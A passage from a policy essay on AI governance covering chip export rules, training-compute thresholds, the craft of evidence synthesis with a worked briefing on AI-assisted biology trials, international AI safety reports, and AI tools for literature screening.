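| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.35 | No | No |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |

These scores come from Nvidia's published speeds. The 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest speed claimed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, excluding a faster mode that skips zeros. This makes the rule easy to apply, because nobody has to test a chip in a laboratory, but the regulator depends on the manufacturer's figures.

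The H20 looks poor in the table's earlier columns, but it has more memory bandwidth than the H100 or the A100. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory, and neither rule limited it. It matters most for inference, because the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token of a reply. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. The H20 can read 4,000 GB per second, so it can produce at most 4,000 / 70, or about 57, tokens per second for a single user. The H100, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, can produce at most 48, and the A100 at most 29. The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the weights for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

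A chip engineer could have explained this in 2023. But the Bureau had written its limits to catch chips useful for training, and few people in policy then expected inference to matter as much. OpenAI did not release o1, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before replying, until September 2024. So the drafters probably misjudged where AI was heading more than they misunderstood chips, and a machine learning expert might have made the same mistake.

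In the 2023 document, the Bureau tells one commenter that it has kept the criterion on link speed, but the new limits contain no such criterion. The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients that the Bureau had removed it. Someone who searched the document for "transfer rate" and relied on that reply without reading the limits would have reported the rule wrongly.

### Licences and rented chips

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the American government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The government had identified the specification that mattered, but only about a year after the H20 went on sale. That summer it let sales resume. In January 2026 it went further and said it would consider, case by case, allowing sales to China of chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both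 conditions, with a score of about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

Memory bandwidth thus entered the published criteria as part of a decision to sell China better chips. Knowing about chip design would not have helped anyone predict this. The government had spent three years drafting increasingly precise rules to keep such chips out of China, and that work lost most of its importance when the policy changed.

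Renting posed a different problem, because a Chinese company that uses a chip over the internet can train a model without the chip crossing a border. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Congressman Mike Lawler argued that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Foreseeing this takes hardly any technical knowledge beyond knowing that a developer doesn't have to be in the same building as the chips.

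In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) explains that the law gave the government power over exports of chips but not over remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in September 2024, and passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

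The House vote did not close the gap by itself. In April 2026, The Lobby's page tracking the Remote Access Security Act still listed the bill as awaiting action in the Senate banking committee. According to Baker McKenzie, even if the bill passed, it would only allow the Commerce Department to write rules on remote access, and only for items whose use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Officials had identified the problem by 2023. It persisted because they lacked legal authority, not because of ignorance or haste, and more technical staff could not have supplied that authority.

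### Counting the operations in a training run

Laws on AI models use training compute as a threshold for extra requirements. The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on advanced models, SB 53, uses the same figure.

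A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token of training text, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition to produce the model's prediction, which is two operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. The formula leaves out some smaller parts of the calculation.

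Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, and a later version with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller model is under both thresholds. The larger is at nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

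The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the right inputs is harder. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 37 billion of those parameters for any one token. Using 37 billion in the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. A civil servant who took the 671 billion figure from a press article would get 6.0 × 10^25, far above the threshold. That would overestimate the compute by a factor of 18 and lead to the wrong legal conclusion.

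A regulator who doesn't trust a company's description of its model can estimate the training computation from the chips. Suppose the company runs 10,000 A100s for 90 days. At full speed, each performs 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, but chips in a large cluster are idle much of the time. If they average 40% of full speed, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25, while at 45% it is 1.1 × 10^25, just over. The percentage depends on how well the company's engineers arrange the work, and an inspector who has never run such a cluster would struggle to tell whether the company had reported it honestly.

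### What training compute leaves out

Even a correct count of training compute can be a poor guide to capability, because developers have found ways to make models more capable without adding much to the count. One is to let the model compute for longer before it answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token reply. If it first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many, and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. None of these operations count towards the threshold. The extra training that teaches a model to reason does count, but a user who then pays for more reasoning gets a more capable system with the same training compute.

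Model distillation causes a different error. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Under the preamble to the AI Act, computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts, which adds 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23. The total is still less than a tenth of the European threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that gave the large model its abilities don't count towards the small one.

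A small model trained by distillation usually remains weaker than its teacher, especially on subjects the examples did not cover, but it can still gain significant ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its large reasoning model R1. It reported that a version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek chose the tests and had an interest in the result, but it published the weights, so others could check.

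A drafter in 2023 could have known about distillation, which researchers had used for years, but the importance of long reasoning was much harder to foresee. Both problems get worse with time, because improvements in training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models. If it is set too low, it also covers weaker models than its drafters intended.

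### Regulating companies by what they spend

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks lawmakers should regulate the company instead of the model. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes most proposed AI regulation. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested that rules on advanced AI could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development.

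They argue partly that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, for the reasons above. A spending test applies whether a company puts its money into longer training, better data or more reasoning. They also argue that many of the risks come from how a company as a whole behaves. A law that starts from a single released model may miss whether the company protects its weights from thieves, or uses a powerful model internally for months before release. Governments already regulate large banks as institutions, without assessing each loan separately. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups and universities.

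Ball worries more broadly about writing today's assumptions into law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that "regulation invites path dependency" and that people were still far from understanding the shape of the long-term problem. The chip rules give this some support, since companies designed products around numbers that the government later abandoned.

But spending is also a technical measurement, and companies can manipulate it. Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year, and a company spends $800 million on researchers and experiments and $400 million on chips that it uses partly for research and partly to serve customers. Whether the law applies depends on how the company divides the $400 million between the two uses. A company could also move research into a subsidiary or a partner firm, so the law would need rules on ownership. And a small firm that cheaply distils a dangerous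 model would escape a spending test just as it escapes a compute threshold. Writing such a rule well requires knowledge of accounting and company law more than of machine learning, which may be an advantage, because governments already employ people who know those fields.

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that training compute is a crude measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on evaluations to decide what the developer must do. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Training compute also tracks cost. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of full speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, so nearly all academic research falls below both thresholds.

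A filter of this sort can catch some harmless models without much trouble if the closer look is quick and inexpensive. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because no one will then examine it. To deal with both errors, the AI Act allows a developer above 10^25 to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology advances. These powers answer much of the case against a fixed number, but only if the Commission has staff who can recognise a model that the filter has missed. A regulator that adopts a simple measure to reduce its need for expertise will still need experts to handle the exceptions.

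The European threshold seems to reflect compromise more than ignorance. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the French company Mistral also lobbied against them. The final agreement kept the duties but reserved the heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which very few models had then reached. That narrow reach helps explain why the negotiators could agree on the number, and it is easy to miss if the number is judged only as an estimate of danger.

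California's SB 53 has since combined the two approaches. It applies some duties to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and heavier ones only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue test exempts small companies that rent a lot of computing power from the heavier duties, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that have not started selling anything.

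### Laws that assumed tools nobody had

A cooperative company can at least count its training compute, but some AI laws call for measurements that nobody knew how to make when legislators wrote the laws. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for such cases in five documents: the AI Act, Biden's executive order, an earlier White House blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", and two sets of Chinese provisions, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. They sorted the technical demands into data, compute, models and outputs, and compared them with what researchers could do at the time. The same group later published the longer survey of open problems mentioned at the start.

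The review quotes selected passages and does not count or score every requirement, so it shows that mismatches existed but not how common they were. It omits China's 2023 measures on generative AI for lack of space. Some of the gaps it identified have since narrowed.

| What the documents asked for | What was missing in 2024 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data checked for bias (EU) | An agreed technical definition of fairness | Little, since people disagree about what is fair |
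| Protection of personal data (US and China) | A reliable way to stop language models from revealing training data | Developers have better defences but no guarantee |
| Reports on large training runs (EU and US) | A way to detect a run that the developer has not declared | The US order has gone; detection is still a research problem |
| Standardised evaluations (EU and US) | Tests for many risks, and confidence in the existing ones | A 2025 European code sets out a procedure, but doubts about the tests remain |
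| Labels on synthetic content (US) | Reliable detection of unmarked content | Large companies now mark their output; unmarked text is still hard to identify |
| Algorithms that spread "positive energy" (China) | A way to make models follow given values every time | Developers have better control, but users still find ways around it |

The table's rows call for different remedies, although Reuel and colleagues present them all as gaps that more technical research could help close. Research could produce a way to detect secret training runs, but it cannot settle what fairness means. Mathematicians have proved that if two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect credit score generally cannot both indicate the same likelihood of repayment in each group and wrongly flag reliable borrowers equally often in each. A legislator who asks for an unbiased system has to decide which property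 to give up, and needs at least enough technical knowledge to recognize that choice.

Some of the mismatches were not mistakes. The AI Act requires evaluations with standardised tools "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty becomes more demanding as the tools improve. Legislators often set a goal and leave engineers to work out the details, as they did with the European watermark duty. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers were technically able to report large training runs. The government, however, had no way to check whether a developer had failed to report one. Such a law still binds honest companies, though it gives them some reason to resent competitors who ignore it.

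Leaving the details until later gives power to whoever writes them. Reuel and colleagues point out that standards bodies draw most of their expertise from the industry that the standards will govern. This is a much bigger problem when a strict standard would cost the experts' employers money than when a standard only makes products compatible. Governments have few experts of their own to send. The paper cites figures showing that fewer than 1% of new American PhDs in AI took government jobs, while more than 65% went to companies. Those figures come from a 2017 publication, and the government share may be higher now because governments have since set up institutes to recruit such people.

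The paper gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can go wrong. Before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration had classified the flight-control software involved in both crashes as low-risk, so it received less scrutiny. Industry pressure and a shortage of resources contributed, but the agency's engineers also did not fully understand how the software could behave. They were qualified and worked at one of the world's most experienced safety regulators, but their general knowledge of aircraft did not make up for the gap in their understanding of this software.

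## How literature synthesis is done, and what skill it takes

Officials who regulate AI rarely have time to read the research behind their own rules. They rely on people who read it for them, and whose mistakes can go straight into law. In two short essays, neither about policy, researchers argue that explaining other people's work is a job in its own right.

### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare learning a research subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes a little taller. They think the climb, which most people treat as a rite of passage, could be far easier, because much of the difficulty comes from ideas that researchers published and never went back to explain properly. They call the missing explanations research debt, after the technical debt that programmers create when they write code quickly and leave someone else to clean it up.

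Their argument is based on the total effort of explaining and understanding an idea, a + bN, where a is the effort to explain it, b is the effort each reader spends understanding it, and N is the number of readers. Suppose a researcher writes up a result in 10 hours and each reader needs 3 hours to follow it. With 200 readers, the total is 610 hours. If the researcher spends 50 hours on the write-up and reading time falls to 1 hour, the total is 250. With fewer than 20 readers, the extra care takes more time than it saves. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours per post.

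A briefing for a minister is worth writing even though it may have only one reader, because the minister would otherwise never read the research, and their decision affects many other people.

Research debt comes partly from poor writing, but Olah and Carter point out that researchers also often have a much better version of an idea in their heads than the one they published. A distiller has to talk to people to find this out, as with the physicists' doubts about Weber's paper.

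John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), applied the idea to his own field in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He had recently spent about two months working out how to explain a mathematical result before publishing it, and he still wasn't happy with the explanation. He proposed two jobs. An independent distiller would take published work, explain its purpose, invent new examples and find the central idea behind the mathematics. An adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or team and write up their thinking as they went, which would save them time and might also help the research. Wentworth expected the scarcest skills to be inventing an example while reading a mathematical argument and seeing the intuition behind it. Distillers would also have to do most of the work of understanding the researcher and making the material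 clear to the reader.

Wentworth wanted people to explain one researcher's mathematics to other researchers. Writing for policymakers takes less mathematics but more judgement about evidence, because the writer has to combine many studies, some of them wrong, and decide how much to trust each one.

One objection to literature synthesis is that summaries lose caveats. A paper may contain thirty qualifications while a briefing has room for two, and the briefing's reader cannot tell what is missing. The best defence is to choose the two that would change the decision, which is much harder than shortening the text.

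Distillers also get little credit. Olah and Carter wrote that many people wanted to do this work but had no career path, because other researchers did not see it as a real contribution. Distill, the online journal that published their essay and tried to change this, stopped taking papers in 2021. *Evidence synthesis for policy* (2018), by the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences, describes a similar problem in British universities, where research funding and assessment mainly reward original results. After Wentworth's essay, contests and training programmes got many beginners to write distillations, with mixed results. Writing a summary is a good way to learn a subject, but the summary may not be much use to anyone else.

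### Four kinds of review

Academics publish more than two million papers a year, and a single study rarely answers a policy question. How thoroughly a reviewer can search depends mostly on when the decision is due.

| Type | Purpose | Usual time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | Answer a narrow question from all the relevant studies, using rules fixed in advance | Many months, often more than a year | May arrive after the decision |
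| Rapid review | Answer an urgent question with a narrower search or fewer checks | Days to a few months | Higher risk of bias |
| Scoping review | Map what researchers have studied and where the gaps are | Several months | Usually doesn't judge whether the findings are right |
| Living review | Keep an answer current by repeating the search and adding new studies | No end date | Needs permanent staff |

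The Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences argue that a synthesis that is 80% complete before a decision may be considerably more useful than a fuller one finished the day after, provided its authors acknowledge how haste limited it. Britain's environment department, for example, gives its staff three months to write a neutral statement of the evidence on a topic, using a method adapted from medical reviews. Emergencies leave much less time. When an earthquake caused the power failure at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, government scientists had to combine evidence from nuclear engineers and health experts quickly enough to advise British citizens in Japan.

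The same report gives the Ebola epidemic that began in 2013 as another example, but places it in East Africa instead of West Africa. Anyone who had followed the epidemic would have noticed the error, which is a good reason to have a specialist read even a well-organised synthesis.

The academies set out four principles, with a checklist for each, in a short companion leaflet, the Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences' *Principles for good evidence synthesis for policy*:

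- **Inclusive:** involve policymakers, consider many types of evidence, and use people with a range of skills.
- **Rigorous:** use the most complete body of evidence that is feasible, reduce bias, and get an independent review.
- **Transparent:** describe the question, methods and sources, admit uncertainty and disagreement, and declare interests.
- **Accessible:** write in plain language, finish in time to be useful, and publish free online.

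These can conflict. A more complete search takes longer, and a policymaker who helps frame the question may frame it to get a convenient answer. Publishing the search terms and the reasons for leaving studies out at least lets others see if that has happened.

The leaflet lists people a team might need, including subject experts, statisticians, database specialists, and writers who are usually not experts in the subject. Olah and Carter seem to disagree, saying that explaining research takes as much understanding as discovering it and that less skilled non-experts cannot do it. But they meant inventing better notation and new ways to think about an idea. A policy writer who can consult a subject expert doesn't have to do that, though one who works alone needs to know more.

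### A minister asks about biological weapons

Suppose a minister asks in late 2026 whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The first step is to find out what the minister might do with the answer. If the government is considering a law that would make AI companies block certain biology requests, it matters who gets the help, with which models, and how much better they do than with a search engine. A more useful question would therefore be how much current AI models help untrained people, and how much they help trained teams, with the work a biological weapon requires, compared with the internet alone.

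The next step is to search for evidence. Much of it is in preprints (papers released before peer review) and in documents that AI companies publish with new models, so a search limited to academic journals would miss most of it. Software can now do part of the searching and sorting, but somebody still has to know that the company documents exist.

The distiller must then choose a rule for selecting studies before looking at their results. A sensible rule here would be to include studies of people using AI and exclude tests of AI alone. For instance, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result is informative about the model, but it is little evidence of whether a novice in a laboratory could make use of it.

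### Appraising a trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants received only safety training and a general course on using AI, and had to find the procedures and choose the materials themselves.

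The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that resemble the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing particles of a harmless kind of virus often used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The result is good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, so it doesn't show that AI was useless or a hindrance. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

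After the main comparison was inconclusive, the researchers pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They put the chance of at least some benefit at about 85%. They devised this analysis after the results were in, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

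The numbers are easy to misuse. The 1.42 is for a single typical task. The estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying the 6.6% success rate by 1.42 is a mistake. The paper also gives 2.62 as the upper end of two intervals, the pooled one and the one for the raw comparison, which starts at 0.24. This looks like a coincidence, but someone checking a briefing against the paper could easily match the number to the wrong result.

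People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board. The researchers say funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from, so it would have been hard to bias the result.

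Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists beforehand. The forecasters expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so a minister who had asked them in early 2025 would have heard that AI more than doubles a novice's chances.

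A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He still thinks such trials should be one source of evidence among several. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and other people may later build tools that make the same models more useful. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new leading models while it was running, and the models tested in any trial of this kind will be out of date by the time the results are published.

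### What Anthropic said about well-resourced groups

For newer models, a distiller has to rely on what the developers publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it can help them do more than they otherwise could. It judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, which is the ability to replace one of the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

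The evidence comes mostly from small exercises. In one, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no pair worked without AI, so nobody measured the time saved. In another exercise, five teams of three drew up scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic says it could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

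Anthropic was also judging its own product. It had a reason to play down the danger because it sells the model, and it may have had some reason to play it up because it advertises its caution. An outsider can't tell which mattered more.

The distinction between a precaution and a finding is particularly easy to lose. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and it applies safeguards accordingly. But it says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has this ability. A briefing that said Anthropic had "found" that the model helps such people would misstate its position.

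### Reconciling the studies

Another study seems to directly contradict the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks on which experts had been tested.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang | Anthropic |
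|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Novices working alone | Novices | Mostly scientists with PhDs, many in teams |
| AI models | Several, from mid-2025 | Several | One, from 2026 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Biology problems on a computer | Plans and designs on paper |
| Compared with | Internet only | Internet only | Mostly the judgement of experts |
| Finding | No clear difference in completing the core tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Significant help, in the company's judgement |

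All three findings could be true. An AI model can answer written problems, but it can't do the manual work of keeping cells free of contamination. Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of the models even on a computer. Trained scientists can catch more of the errors and already have the manual skills, which may be why Anthropic worries more about them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the three studies differ in several ways at once and no published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with such laboratory work.

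The size of the ratios can also mislead. "Four times as accurate" could mean 20% against 5% or 80% against 20%, which would worry a minister to very different degrees. A good briefing gives the underlying rates where possible.

### How sure to sound

Medical reviewers often use a scheme called GRADE, which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and lose a grade for each serious weakness. The laboratory trial loses one because so few people succeeded. As evidence about novices using 2026 models, it loses at least one more because the models it tested are older, which leaves it at low. Anthropic's exercises would rate lower still, since most had no comparison group and nobody tested the designs. A low grade means that the answer could easily change. Ministers often take it to mean that the danger is small, so the briefing has to prevent that misreading.

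A good distiller might send this:

> In a laboratory trial in summer 2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI succeeded at the main steps of making a harmless virus, compared with 5 of 76 novices with only the internet. So few succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, and newer models are more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its most capable model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, though it based this on small exercises and did not test the designs in a laboratory. The evidence is too weak to reassure us about novices using today's models, and it gives some reason for concern about trained teams.

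The message leaves out the estimate of 1.42 because the minister would probably remember it as "AI makes terrorists 40% more successful". The distiller should have the figure and its interval ready in case someone asks. Even a short summary can keep the most important caveat. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also reports near the top that there was no significant advantage on the full set of core tasks but that the trend was positive.

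The message also doesn't recommend a law. The same evidence could support restrictions on AI models, better checks on synthetic DNA orders, or another trial, and the choice depends on costs and priorities that none of these studies measured.

| Step | Knowledge it used in this case |
|---|---|
| Framing the question | What the government could decide; why a comparison with the internet matters |
| Searching | Where AI companies publish their safety tests |
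| Selecting | The difference between testing a model and testing a person who uses it |
| Appraising | Statistical power, intervals, and analyses chosen after the results; enough biology to see what the trial left out |
| Reconciling | What safeguards do, how quickly models change, and why laboratory skill is hard to learn from text |
| Stating confidence | A grading scheme and its limits |
| Writing | Which numbers a busy reader will misremember |

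The synthesis mostly required statistics. It needed little machine learning, and someone who met the technical minimum for policy research would know nearly all of it. The biology is more of a risk for a generalist. For example, Hong and colleagues mention that they made the DNA task simpler than it would be in reality, and only a specialist could say how much that matters. It would be sensible to have a virologist read the three sentences before they go out.

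### Maas's map of the field

In November 2023, Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, published *Advanced AI Governance*, a much broader literature review that covers research on governing the most capable AI systems. He sorted the research into three groups. The first clarifies the problem, for instance by estimating how fast AI will advance or by looking for lessons in the history of other technologies. The second identifies who could address the problem and what powers they have. The third makes concrete proposals.

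This is closest to a scoping review. A researcher who wants to work on licensing, for example, can use it to find out what others have proposed and avoid repeating their work. Such repetition is the kind of debt that Olah and Carter described. The review is much less useful to a minister who wants to know whether licensing works. No government had tried most of these proposals, so nobody could have known whether they worked.

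A single author can keep the categories consistent across law, history, economics and computer science, which a committee would find difficult. But readers then see the field through one person's categories, and a subject that fits none of them can look less important than it is. Reviews also go out of date. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month after Maas's review came out, so some of the proposals it listed soon became law. Maas needed to understand a very wide range of arguments well enough to categorize them, but he didn't have to do the calculations in a technical paper to see which question it addressed.

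### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most ambitious synthesis in the field. Governments agreed to commission it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to each full report. The reports cover what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and governments might reduce those risks, but they don't recommend particular policies.

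A core group of writers drafts the text and revises it after comments from senior advisers, outside reviewers and a panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments and by international bodies such as the United Nations. Governments can comment through their nominees, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. The British government provides the secretariat.

A yearly report was too slow for the subject, so the team published two shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. This brought the project somewhat closer to a living review. But Hong and colleagues published their trial about two weeks after the 2026 edition, so a minister who relied on that edition for the latest on biological weapons would have missed the largest laboratory study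 on the question.

Some critics say the report underplays loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition said that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others in between thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. That account was accurate, but the critics worry that a minister who reads "experts disagree" will put the matter aside and turn to fraud or deepfakes, where there are cases to count.

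A synthesis of published evidence will always contain more about harms that have already happened. The writers could hardly have given a probability that the experts did not share, and taking one side would have reduced the report's authority with governments. But the criticism is fair as a point about writing. As in the biology briefing, the writers had to make clear that weak evidence of a danger is different from evidence that the danger is small. A writer can do this without taking sides, by saying how bad the outcome would be and what observations would suggest it is more or less likely.

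### Line by line with governments

The obvious model for a body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which United Nations agencies set up in 1988. Its scientists write long assessments of the research. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

The summary has unusual political weight because a government can't easily dismiss a text that its own delegates approved. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the panel for a special report on warming of 1.5°C, and the report's findings shaped many national targets.

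The main harm is that the summary leaves findings out. The scientists can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they can't stop delegates from blocking one that is true and inconvenient. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had removed most of the substance from that part of the summary, because nearly any clear statement about existing agreements offended someone. The full chapter kept its findings, so a distiller who reads only the summary of a climate report will miss some of them, and these will tend to be the ones that matter most in negotiations.

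The AI report was designed to be more independent of governments than the climate panel's summary, and governments are less committed to it as a result. According to *Time* magazine, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the previous one. Under the climate panel's rules, an unhappy government of that size could have held up the summary until the others gave way. The AI report came out anyway, but without a text that the American government had approved and could be expected to follow.

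In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence, which should be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The summaries are meant to inform a new series of meetings between governments, the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Many of the same scientists could end up reviewing much the same papers for both bodies, which would be a poor use of people whom Olah and Carter describe as already scarce.

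## What AI research tools change

Expert reviewers would be less scarce if software did more of the reviewing. Language models can already find papers, judge which are relevant, copy results into a table and write a summary with references. They do some of these steps much better than others.

### Finding and sorting the papers

AI tools have quickly become better at finding papers. In 2023, Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT to find papers for a literature review, and two-thirds of those it listed did not exist. They firmly advised against using it for research. Two years later, they tried again with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web. It found real and influential papers, and they reversed their advice. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) recount both experiments in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*. However, a systematic review needs nearly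 all the relevant papers, and the influential ones are the easiest to find.

After a search, reviewers screen the results by reading each title and abstract to decide whether the paper deserves a full reading. This takes a person about 89 seconds per paper, and a search can return thousands. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested models on 34,528 papers from 24 published reviews, in which human reviewers had kept 12% of the papers. Two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, rejected 53% and 48%, respectively, of the papers the reviewers had kept. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, rejected 34% of them but also let through more irrelevant papers.

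DeepSeek V4 Pro screened 87% of the papers correctly. A program that rejected every paper would have been right on 88%, because so few were relevant. The share of relevant papers a screening tool finds is therefore a much better basis for choosing one than its overall accuracy.

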